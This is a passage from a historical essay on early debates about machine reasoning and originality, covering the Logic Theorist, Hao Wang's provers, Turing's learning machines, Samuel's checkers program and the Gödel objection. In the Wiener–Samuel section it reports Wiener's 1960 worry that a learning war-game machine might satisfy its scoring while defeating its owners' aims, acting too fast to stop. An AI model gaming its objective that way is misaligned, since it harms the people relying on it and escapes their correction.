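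Any clerk could check this, but choosing that axiom and that substitution from all the possible ones is hard. If ten steps are possible at each stage, a two-step proof is one of 100 candidates and an eight-step proof is one of 100 million. Another rule of the system, called detachment, makes the search harder. It allows anyone who has proved both A and "A implies B" to conclude B, so someone trying to prove B could begin with any A, of any length.

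The Logic Theorist used several rules of thumb to cut down the search. It worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. To prove B, it looked through the axioms and the theorems already proved for one of the form "A implies B", and then took A as its new goal. It also compared the shape of a goal with the shape of each known theorem, and skipped those that looked too different. This saved a great deal of time, but it could also skip a theorem that the proof needed.

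Before the Logic Theorist ran on a computer, Simon gave family members and some students cards that each held part of its instructions, and they acted out the program. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* repeats the remark that this was "nature imitating art imitating nature". Shaw then got the program running on RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the one in the book.

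Russell took the news well. He replied to Simon that he wished he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand", according to a biography quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010). The inventors tried to publish the new proof with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* refused. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* suggests that the journal did not want a machine as an author. Another common version is that the editors thought a new proof of such an elementary theorem was not worth printing.

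The Logic Theorist did more than sort combinations. It had to choose among possible steps, it gave up on some of them, and its inventors did not know in advance which theorems it would prove. To that extent it met Mays's demand that a machine should reach its answers in the right way. Newell, Shaw and Simon conceded in 1958 that all the available data on human problem solving were qualitative, so they could not yet test in any detail whether the program reached its answers as people do. People had also chosen every theorem it tried to prove.

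### Wang's faster program

Hao Wang, a Chinese-born logician, thought the Logic Theorist was a poor way to prove theorems. He spent the summer of 1958 writing his own programs at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, and reported the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960). His first program, of about 1,000 lines, used a method from mathematical logic that always gives an answer for the kind of statement the Logic Theorist tried to prove.

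The method amounts to trying to make the theorem false and checking whether this leads to a contradiction. In Theorem 2.45, "not (P or Q)" implies "not-P". For this to be false, "not (P or Q)" would have to be true, making P and Q both false, and "not-P" would have to be false, making P true. P cannot be both true and false, so the theorem holds. Each step removes one "not", "or" or similar word, so the process must end. The program printed the steps as a proof.

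| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.45 | proved in 12 minutes | proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | gave up after 23 minutes | proved in about 6 seconds |
| First 52 theorems | proved 38 | proved all in under 5 minutes |

Wang's program proved about 220 theorems from the first five chapters in 37 minutes. Most of that time went on reading cards and printing, and less than three minutes on calculation. His IBM 704 was faster than the JOHNNIAC, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap.

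Newell, Shaw and Simon had justified their rules of thumb by comparison with a mechanical method that would have taken thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly bad mechanical method. He granted that comparing such different approaches might look unfair, but added that the three had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". Wang was right about theorem proving, but his criticism does not apply to their other aim, explaining how people solve problems. A psychologist learns very little from a program that outdoes people by working in a way they never would.

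Wang's method had limits too. The length of a proof can double with each connecting word in the theorem, and one theorem with thirteen occurrences of "if and only if" needed about 16,000 lines. The program took almost half an hour to settle it, without printing the proof. Turing had shown in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every case in predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some". Wang's third program could still prove 139 of the 158 examples in *Principia* because they turned out to be easy, and he explained what changes would let it prove the rest. He accepted that a machine would need strategies for harder mathematics, though he distrusted the glamour of the word "heuristic".

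He also noticed that this third program would print the lines of a proof in quick succession and then stop, sometimes for over two minutes, "as if it were thinking hard". During the pause it was trying substitutions one after another.

### Choosing what to prove

Wang's second program bears most directly on reasoning in the wider sense, because he wanted to know whether a machine could pick out the theorems worth proving. The program combined symbols into statements, tested each one, and kept the true ones that were not trivial. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 statements and stored some 1,000 theorems. Wang called the result disappointing. His tests for triviality were so crude that they let nearly everything through, and he did not try to analyse the output.

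He suggested some better tests, such as one that might count a theorem as "deep" if it is short to state but has only long proofs. But he admitted that it is hard to find a mechanical rule that predicts which ideas will matter. He expected machines to help mathematicians sooner by filling in and checking the details of proofs that people had sketched. The evidence supported the sceptics of the 1950s on this point, since machines could deduce quickly and search a little, but no program had shown any judgement about what was interesting.

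### The predictions of 1957

Simon and Newell held a very different view. On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to help organisations make decisions. Simon and Newell published the speech in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts.

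The speech contains their answer to critics like Mays. Simon told the audience that computers had so far handled problems with an exact goal and a known method of solution, but that most problems managers face have neither. People get by with rules of thumb, which programmers could now give to a computer, so he concluded that "intuition, insight, and learning" no longer belonged only to human beings. His main evidence was the Logic Theorist, and he conceded that there were still very few successful examples. On this view insight is a kind of guided search, and a machine that searches in the same way has it. Mays would have replied that the symbols still meant nothing to the machine. Simon never accepted that the comparison with a computer was a figure of speech, and in a statement that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, he called programs that simulate human thought psychological theories in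 their own right.

He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

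The speech drew some mockery. A letter in the same journal, titled *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions.

By the end of 1967 the best chess program played like a modest club player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. No computer had found an important new theorem by 1967 either. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and AI systems have since proved far harder theorems. The prediction about music is hard to judge, because Simon and Newell did not name the critics or set a standard. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the results were interesting. In psychology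 the idea that the mind processes information spread widely, but most theories in 1967 were not computer programs.

Simon and Newell had generalised from a few successes on small problems. Shannon's figures had already shown that this was risky, because each further move ahead multiplies the work, so a program that can look two moves ahead may be far from able to look ten ahead. When William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, asked Simon in 1998 for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied that all four predictions had been "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He added that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

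## Originality and learning: "whatever we know how to order it to perform"

Simon believed that a program could have insight. Many people who built computers thought that whatever a program found was the work of its programmers. Turing called this view "Lady Lovelace's objection", after a remark Ada Lovelace published in 1843 about Babbage's unbuilt Analytical Engine.

### From Lovelace to Hartree

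Lovelace (1815–1852) worked closely with Babbage. According to *An Enchantress of Number?*, her only scholarly paper was a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, with much longer notes of her own. She saw that the Engine could work on things other than numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits her with suggesting that it might compose elaborate music. But she wanted to correct exaggerated ideas of its powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

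A century later Douglas Hartree made the same point without having read her. On 7 November 1946 *The Times* printed his letter objecting to the newspapers' phrase "electronic brain". He wrote that operators set up these machines, which "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Bernardo Gonçalves quotes the letter in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). On the same day the *Daily Telegraph* published interviews with Hartree and Turing about the ACE. Hartree said that the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator, and he linked contempt for human reason with Nazism. Turing expected that in perhaps thirty years people would put questions to the machine as easily as they did to each other.

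Hartree returned to the subject in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949). He wrote that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand, even when the instructions involve "judgment". By then he had found Lovelace's notes and could quote her. Gonçalves thinks Hartree was the first computer pioneer of the twentieth century to do so.

Hartree allowed that it might be possible to build electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or in which one could set up a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. (A conditioned reflex is a learned response, such as a dog salivating at a bell it has often heard before its dinner.) He called whether this was possible a stimulating and exciting question, but wrote that the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to have this property.

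It is unclear which time Hartree meant. Turing took it to be Lovelace's, and declared himself in "thorough agreement". Gonçalves's *Can machines think? The controversy that led to the Turing test* treats the sentence as a reply to a 1947 lecture by Turing, and so as a denial that the computers of the 1940s could learn. This seems the likelier reading, since Hartree had just recounted the quarrel of 1946. If so, Turing made Hartree sound more sympathetic to Turing's position than he was.

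Hartree and Turing disagreed partly because they wanted computers for different things. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves describes Hartree as impressed by computers' speed and interested in using them for physics, energy, logistics and warfare, whereas Turing was thinking of biology and the mind.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument is:

1. A computer carries out its instructions and does nothing else.
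2. People write the instructions.
3. So people have put in everything that comes out, and the computer produces nothing new.

Turing accepted that people write a computer's initial instructions and that the computer carries them out. If it does anything else, he told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, it has made a mistake. But he denied that this rules out originality.

The argument also assumes that people who write instructions know what will come of them. That is nearly true of a payroll program, because its author wants to know exactly what the machine is doing at every stage. But the assumption can fail if the instructions have more consequences than anybody can work out in advance, or if the machine's later behaviour depends on experience that the programmer did not supply. Turing used both points, beginning with experience.

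Lovelace's own sentence is milder than the version people quote against machines because, as Turing pointed out in a footnote, it does not contain the word "only". Taken alone, it means that the Engine will do anything people can specify. The limit comes from the sentence before it, where she wrote that the Engine originates nothing, and from Hartree's letter, which does include "only".

### Instructions that change

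In the 1947 lecture (reprinted in Copeland 2004, *The Essential Turing*), Turing said that people had so far treated computers as slaves, giving them only jobs that somebody had thought out in detail, and asked whether this was necessary. He imagined a machine whose initial tables of instructions could alter those same tables when there was good reason. After a time the tables might have changed "out of all recognition" while the machine still did worthwhile calculations. It might even get the kind of result its makers had wanted, but much more efficiently. Nobody would have foreseen its progress when they put in the first instructions. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master but added much more by his own work, and thought that one would then be "obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence".

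Turing admitted that letting a machine alter its own instructions "does not get us very far". A program may add 1,000,000 to one of its instructions to reach the next number in a list, but the programmer planned every such alteration. A learning machine need not rewrite its instructions, since it can change some of the numbers they refer to, as the most successful learning program of the 1950s did. The objection weakens only when the changes depend on something the programmer did not know. Turing therefore wanted the machine to have contact with human beings. He suggested chess, because an opponent's moves would provide that contact automatically, and guessed that a few million binary digits of storage would be enough to make real progress at it.

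Turing also wanted machines to be compared fairly with mathematicians. He thought a mathematician's long training was rather like putting instruction tables into a machine. Even with that training, he said, "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge", and he asked why anyone should expect more of a machine.

### Teacher and pupil

Turing spent the following academic year on leave in Cambridge. In the summer of 1948 he reported to the NPL on how far a machine might imitate the higher parts of the brain. The laboratory's director called the report, "Intelligent Machinery", a "schoolboy's essay", and it remained unpublished until 1968.

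In the report Turing listed five reasons why people thought intelligent machines impossible. One was that any intelligence in a machine is "nothing but a reflection" of its creator's. He replied that this was like giving a teacher credit for his pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, but he would not claim the results unless he had told them to the pupil. He would have foreseen the pupil's work only in very broad outline, not in detail. Turing thought that the same situation already arose in a small way with "paper machines", sets of rules for playing chess that a person carries out by hand. Playing against one, he wrote, gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

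Another reason was the simplicity of the machines people knew. Turing quoted the detective novelist Dorothy Sayers, who wrote in *The Mind of the Maker* that it is the nature of a machine to do the same thing over and over again. He answered that the ACE could go through about 10^60,000 operations without repetition. This must be a slip, because he gave the ACE's storage capacity as 60,000 bits, which allows 2^60,000 states, or about 10^18,000. Even that is more than any machine could get through. But Turing's reply does not answer Sayers completely, because a machine that counts upwards from one also goes a very long time without repeating itself, and nobody would call it creative.

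### Unorganised machines

A critic might object that a pupil has a mind before the teacher arrives, while a machine has only what people give it. Turing answered by considering machines that nobody had designed for any purpose, which he called "unorganised machines". His simplest kind is a network of identical units wired together at random.

Each unit has two inputs, which come from other units or from itself, and is always in state 0 or state 1. Whenever a central clock ticks, the unit multiplies together the last states of the two units that feed it and subtracts the answer from 1. So it goes to 0 if both were at 1, and to 1 otherwise. In Turing's example of five units, unit 1 takes its inputs from 3 and 2, unit 2 from 3 and 5, unit 3 from 4 and 5, unit 4 from 3 and 4, and unit 5 from 2 and 5. He gave six successive states:

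| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At moment 2, for instance, unit 5 goes to 0 because units 2 and 5 were both at 1 at moment 1. The pattern at moment 6 is the same as at moment 4, so the machine then alternates between two patterns for ever. Larger networks can behave in very complicated ways, and Turing thought networks of this kind were about the simplest model of a nervous system.

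Turing then added a switch to every connection, which someone outside the network can set by sending it a pulse. An open connection passes signals on with 0 and 1 interchanged. A blocked connection always delivers a 1, and a unit with a 1 on one input reverses its other input, so the blocked connection has no influence. By opening some connections and blocking others, a teacher could turn a random network into one that does a definite job. Turing called this kind of outside influence "interference" and regarded education as a case of it. He thought that an infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is an unorganised machine that training organises.

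Turing claimed that such a network, if it had enough units, could do any required job. Copeland shows that this is false as it stands, because no such network can report whether exactly one of two signals is a 1. The claim is true if an open connection passes its signals on unchanged, so the mistake is easy to fix.

A more serious difficulty is that the teacher has to know which connections to change, and setting them one at a time is another way of programming. Turing wanted machines that needed only one or two inputs for their training. Later in the report he described a machine that its teacher controls with two signals, which he called pleasure and pain. The machine starts with an incomplete table of instructions and fills each gap it reaches with a random, provisional entry. A pain signal cancels the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent, so the teacher can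 train the machine by judging its results, without writing instructions.

Turing did all this with pencil and paper. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had not heard of Turing's work, became the first people to simulate a trainable network on a computer. Their networks had at most 128 units and learnt to recognise simple patterns. Clark and Farley also found that randomly destroying up to a tenth of the units in a trained network did not make it any worse at its task.

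### Surprise

In his 1950 article Turing replied to Lovelace by name. His first reply relied on universality. If any discrete-state machine can think for itself, then the Analytical Engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed, because it could have imitated that machine. "Probably this argument did not occur to the Countess or to Babbage," he remarked. The argument is sound, but it shows only that no special kind of computer is necessary, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that any machine can think for itself.

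Turing answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be sure his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This reply casts doubt on human originality but gives no evidence that machines can be original.

Turing preferred the version of the objection that says a machine can never take people by surprise, since he could test it against his own experience. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote. He put this down to his own hurried calculations, in which he would assume that the voltage at one point ought to be the same as at another, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result. He expected critics to say that the surprise was a creative act of his own and did the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the cause is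 a man or a book.

Surprise of this kind is weak evidence of originality, because a leaking roof can also surprise its owner. Turing argued more convincingly that people expect no surprises from machines because they assume that "as soon as a fact is presented to a mind" all its consequences spring into the mind at once. He considered this assumption useful in many circumstances but false, and thought philosophers and mathematicians were particularly prone to it.

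A puzzle that he used elsewhere in the article shows the mistake. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that is equal to the square of the sum of its digits. The rule determines the answer, but hardly anyone who reads it sees at once that the number is 81. In the same way, a programmer can write every instruction in a program and not know what it will print. The result is logically "already in" the instructions, but it does not follow that anybody knew it. And if working out consequences does not count as originality, most mathematicians are not original, because their theorems are consequences of axioms.

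### The child machine

Turing still had to explain where a program for the imitation game would come from, since he estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write one. He wrote about 1,000 binary digits of program a day, or some fifty of the Manchester machine's 20-bit instructions. At that rate, sixty people working every day of the year would write about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years, just over the 10^9 he thought necessary. With 250 working days a year they would write only 750 million, and the estimate also assumes no mistakes or rewriting. So he looked for a way to avoid writing most of the program.

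Turing wrote that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. So instead of writing a program to imitate an adult, one could write a program to imitate a child and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the child program might be short enough to write. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

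Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learnt, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the structure of the machine in place of heredity, changes to it in place of mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It ought to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can find the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. He thought legs and eyes unnecessary, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, was educated once she and her teacher could communicate.

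The simplest way to teach is by reward and punishment. Turing defined these without assuming that the machine feels anything: a punishment makes the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward makes them more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but admitted that his method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that the method is very slow, because each signal conveys only a yes or a no. He wrote that a child who learned the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every "no", would "feel very sore indeed" by the end. A poem of forty lines, with thirty characters to a line and five bits to a character, would take at least 6,000 signals.

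The machine therefore needs a language in which the teacher can give it orders and information. Turing imagined a machine with rules of logical inference built in, designed to carry out any command it has established. If it holds as established facts that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true, it can infer the command "Do your homework now" and carry it out. Commands might also govern which rule of logic to try first, and the machine could arrive at some of these from its own experience. Turing thought such choices distinguish a brilliant reasoner from a footling one, though both may reason soundly.

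Turing also recommended including a random element in a learning machine, because learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher and many kinds of behaviour would probably do. But systematic search is faster in his own example, which was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who tries 51, 52, 53 and so on reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first attempt, while someone who guesses at random without keeping track will need about 150 attempts on average. Random search does better when there are many solutions, or when a systematic search would begin with a long stretch that contains none.

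A learning machine may seem paradoxical to some readers, because if rules fix everything a machine does, it is unclear how those rules could change. Turing replied that the rules describing how the machine responds to experience stay the same, while the rules that change are more limited and hold only for a time. He compared the changing rules to laws that come and go under the Constitution of the United States. He could therefore accept that a machine always follows its instructions and still maintain that it can learn.

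The teacher of a learning machine, Turing added, will often know very little about what is going on inside it, but may be able to predict some of its behaviour. Someone using a computer for calculation wants a clear picture of its state at every moment, and gets it only "with a struggle". Turing thought this contrast made it strange to claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. He had just conceded, however, that his case rested partly on "recitations tending to produce belief". In one of them he compared a mind to an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds, he thought, are like small piles and produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few respond with a whole theory. He left open whether a machine could be made to do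 the same.

### The first programs that learned

Anthony Oettinger, working at Cambridge, wrote the first programs that learned from experience. They ran on EDSAC in 1951, and he described them in a 1952 article, "Programming a Digital Computer to Learn". According to Copeland, Turing's article had influenced Oettinger considerably.

Oettinger's "response-learning" program responded to a stimulus, and the teacher then expressed approval or disapproval. As training went on, the program made fewer errors and responded correctly to weaker and weaker stimuli. Oettinger judged that it operated at roughly the level of conditioned reflexes. Two years before, Hartree had called it an open question whether a machine could do this. Oettinger also remarked that an observer would find it difficult to work out the mechanism from the behaviour.

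His other program simulated shopping in a world of eight shops. When the operator sent it for an article it had not met before, it visited shops at random until it found the article, memorising a few of the other things in each shop. If it never tried the same shop twice on one trip, a first search would take four and a half visits on average. When the operator sent it for the same article again, or for another that it had memorised, it went straight to the right shop. Oettinger pointed out that it would do well in the imitation game if the interrogator asked only which shop sold a given article.

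The programs show that behaviour can depend on experience that the programmer did not supply. Oettinger could write his shopping program without knowing what was in the shops. But he had decided exactly what it could learn and how. Like Turing's wheel, the program could not have learnt arithmetic, and what it did learn about the shops was not original.

Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster at Harrow, had also been thinking about learning. In May 1951 he heard Turing say on the radio that programming a machine to think would be much like teaching, and he wrote to him that evening. Strachey divided learning from a teacher into three stages. The teacher shows the pupil a few cases of a rule, the pupil picks out what they have in common, and then the pupil tries the rule on further cases and asks questions. He thought the Manchester machine could probably do all of this, though he did not know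 how far it would get before it ran out of storage.

The draughts program that Strachey was writing at the time did not learn. However many games it played, it played no better. He first wrote it for the Pilot ACE, where it failed in July 1951 because of programming errors, and by the time he was ready to try again the engineers had modified the machine. He moved to Manchester, and by the summer of 1952 the program could play a whole game at a reasonable speed. It looked three or four turns ahead, judged the resulting positions by simple rules, and showed the board on a cathode ray tube. Turing expected any machine with a fixed set of responses to have the same inability to improve. In a talk of about 1951, which *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes, he said that such a machine, however elaborate, would be easy to recognise, because it would keep making "the same sort of mistake" and could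 not correct itself.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, took the essentials of Strachey's program and wrote his own for checkers (American draughts). It first ran at the end of 1952, and he added learning in 1955. "Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers", published in 1959, reports his results and describes two learning methods.

The simpler method was to store positions the program had met, along with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. When a later search ended at a stored position, the program could use that score, and so in effect search further ahead than before. This gave it a good opening game and helped it to recognise won and lost endings, but did little for its middle game.

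In the other method, the program changed how it scored positions. It added up sixteen features, such as how freely the pieces could move, each multiplied by a weight. If the formula gave the present position 5 points in the program's favour, but looking several moves ahead gave only 1, the formula had overrated the position. The program then reduced the weights of the features that had counted in its favour and increased those of the features that had counted against it. It could also replace a feature that seemed useless with one from a reserve list. Samuel had written out 38 features in all.

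Samuel had the program practise against itself. One copy, the learner, adjusted its formula as it played, while the other kept its formula fixed for the whole game. If the learner won, the other copy adopted its formula. If the learner lost three times, the program removed the feature with the greatest weight, on the assumption that the formula had gone wrong. After eight or ten hours of play, the program was better at checkers than he was.

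In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against R. W. Nealey, a former champion of Connecticut, who said that nobody had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954. According to Copeland, Nealey then beat it six times in a row. Samuel's program is much better evidence against the objection than Oettinger's, because nobody, including Samuel, knew the weights before the program found them. But Samuel supplied both the features and the rule for adjusting their weights.

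### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener drew on learning programs of this kind in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", an article in *Science* in May 1960. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. He rejected the belief, which he said comforted many people, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it and that people will therefore always be in control. A learning machine may develop a policy that its makers do not understand, and may act on it too fast for them to stop it. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the scoring in the games does not match what its owners want, the machine might win on points even though the nation does not survive.

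Samuel replied in the same journal that September. Although his own program could beat him, he disagreed with Wiener and upheld the objection. A machine has no will, he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He could imagine programs that changed their own rules, or changed the way they changed them, and even machines that designed better machines, but he held that at each level somebody would first have had to tell the machine how to proceed.

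Wiener and Samuel agreed about how such programs work. Wiener was worried about results that nobody foresees, which can be harmful even if every one follows from a programmer's instructions. Samuel was denying that a machine could have purposes of its own, and his evidence supports him, since his program had no goal except winning at checkers. But "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of his program only if "put in" covers consequences that he did not know and could not have worked out by hand. In that sense, the claim does not rule out the dangers Wiener had in mind.

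Samuel also wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Turing had more or less accepted the second view in 1948, when he wrote that "in so far as a man is a machine" he is one subject to very much interference. People do not choose their heredity or their early teachers, so if purposes that come from outside do not count, it is hard to see how human purposes could count. Anyone who thinks the human will does not come from heredity and upbringing can reject this comparison, and for them Samuel's argument stands.

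Machines have since found things that no person knew. In October 2026 Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly a basic problem in logic becomes harder as it grows. One of the company's models had found the core of the method with no human input. The method has no practical use, because any gain would come only on problems far too large for anyone to write down, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). The result refutes the objection that a machine can produce only what people already know how to produce, but it does not refute Samuel's version, because people built and trained the model.

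## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Turing could answer the Lovelace objection by pointing to programs that learned, but no program could answer an argument from pure logic. Several people thought that Gödel's theorem of 1931, which nobody disputed, showed that a person can do something no machine will ever do. Turing, who had proved a closely related theorem, called this the "mathematical objection".

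### What Gödel and Turing proved

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics into a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine could check every proof. He wanted the system to be consistent, meaning it never led to a contradiction, and complete, meaning it settled every question. "We must know, we shall know," he told a meeting of scientists in Königsberg in September 1930. According to *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (Cooper, 2012), the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had announced the result that wrecked this plan the day before, at another meeting in the same city.

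Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, much as computer designers later wrote instructions as numbers. A statement such as "this list of formulas proves that formula" then becomes a statement about two numbers, which anyone can check by arithmetic. So a system that deals with numbers can also express facts about its own proofs. Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence, G, which amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". The rest is short:

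1. Suppose the system contains a proof of G. Then G is false. The system can check the proof by arithmetic, so it also contains a proof that G is false, and it is inconsistent.
2. So if the system is consistent, it contains no proof of G.
3. G means exactly this, so G is true.

Every consistent formal system that covers simple arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove, called its Gödel sentence. Adding this sentence to the axioms only produces a larger system with a Gödel sentence of its own.

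Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, follows from the first. The three steps establish that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system itself can prove this conditional. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if it is consistent.

In 1936 Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every machine, whether that machine will ever do some particular thing, such as print a 0. From this he derived the limit on symbolic logic, which the American logician Alonzo Church had proved a little earlier by a different method.

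### The critical question

In 1950 Turing restated his result as a question put to a machine. The questioner describes some machine in a standard notation and asks, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" Turing wrote that if the machine described has a "comparatively simple relation" to the one being questioned, the answer will be wrong or will never come. He did not specify the relation, but one is easy to supply.

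Call the machine under questioning A. Somebody builds a second machine, B, from a copy of A and a few extra instructions. Whatever anyone asks B, it ignores the question and does the following:

1. It reads its own complete description from its store.
2. It asks its copy of A, "Will B ever answer 'Yes' to any question?"
3. If the copy answers "No", B answers "Yes". If the copy answers "Yes", B answers "No".

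The interrogator then asks A the question about B. If A answers "Yes", the copy does too, so B always answers "No" and A is wrong. If A answers "No", B answers "Yes" to everything and A is wrong again. A can avoid a wrong answer only by never answering, but then B waits for ever, so the correct answer is "No".

Making A cleverer does not help, because B contains everything that A contains. But only A has this difficulty with the question. If A gives no answer, a machine that answers "No" to every question gets this one right. A person can also get it right, but only by knowing that A will give no answer, which they can work out only if they trust A never to give a wrong one.

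### From the theorem to the mind

The argument against thinking machines adds some claims about people. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A machine that reasons works by fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove.
3. A person can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and is not that machine.
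5. This holds for any machine whatever, so no machine is equivalent to a mind.

Gödel's theorem guarantees that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. People disagreed about whether a reasoning machine has to work like a formal system, whether a person can really see that the sentence is true, and what follows from a person outdoing one machine at a time.

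### Must a thinking machine be infallible?

Turing raised the argument against his own position in his London lecture of February 1947. In his version, a machine has to sort the formulas of a logical system into those with a proof and those without. No machine can do this for every formula, so a machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none. A mathematician with the same task would search for new methods of proof and, according to the argument, ought to reach a decision eventually.

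Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could be built to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people readily give them another chance, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought the theorems set no limit on how much intelligence a machine might show if it was not expected to be infallible.

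Turing's 1948 report gives an example. The story goes that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, as a schoolboy, was asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, and wrote down 483 at once. He had presumably noticed that the numbers go up in equal steps, and multiplied their average, 34.5, by 14. Turing imagined the class getting several sums like this, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. Here the ninth number is 112, although equal steps would make it 111. Gauss might have missed this and answered 1,887, when the true total is 1,888. A duller child who added the numbers one by one would not have made that mistake.

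The example shows that an intelligent method can sometimes fail, which is enough to reject any comparison between a machine that is not allowed to make mistakes and a person who is. It does not show that a fallible machine would be any good at mathematics, since a machine that guesses at random is also fallible.

### Polanyi and Newman, 1949

Michael Polanyi used Gödel's theorem against machines in "Can the mind be represented by a machine?", notes he prepared for a discussion at Manchester on 27 October 1949. Mullins, who has studied Polanyi's papers, points out that the notes are dated 13 September. Blum (2010) explains in *Michael Polanyi* that Polanyi thought Gödel had shown that mathematicians can always step outside a formal system, reflect on it and extend it. They could do so without end, but "only by informal methods and not by a machine". A reader of a draft objected in the margin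 that one can formalise the extension too, by using a second system to talk about the first.

Max Newman made much the same objection at the meeting. According to the minutes, which Copeland has published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Newman told Polanyi that a machine can produce the Gödel sentences because a definite rule produces them. He was right, since Gödel's construction works for any formal system, and a computer can carry it out, add the new sentence to its axioms and start again. Writing down a Gödel sentence therefore takes no insight, but the rule does not show whether the original system was consistent, and without knowing that, nobody can say that the sentence is true.

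Newman thought logic could not settle the question of mind and machine. The question rested on a belief that machines cannot do anything radically new, and people would have to test that belief by experiment. He was more interested in whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper, which seemed to him to need "an original set of syntheses", but in 1949 nobody could say. The 3-SAT algorithm of 2026 goes some way towards an answer, but people had already posed the problem it settled, whereas Gödel had to see that there was something to prove.

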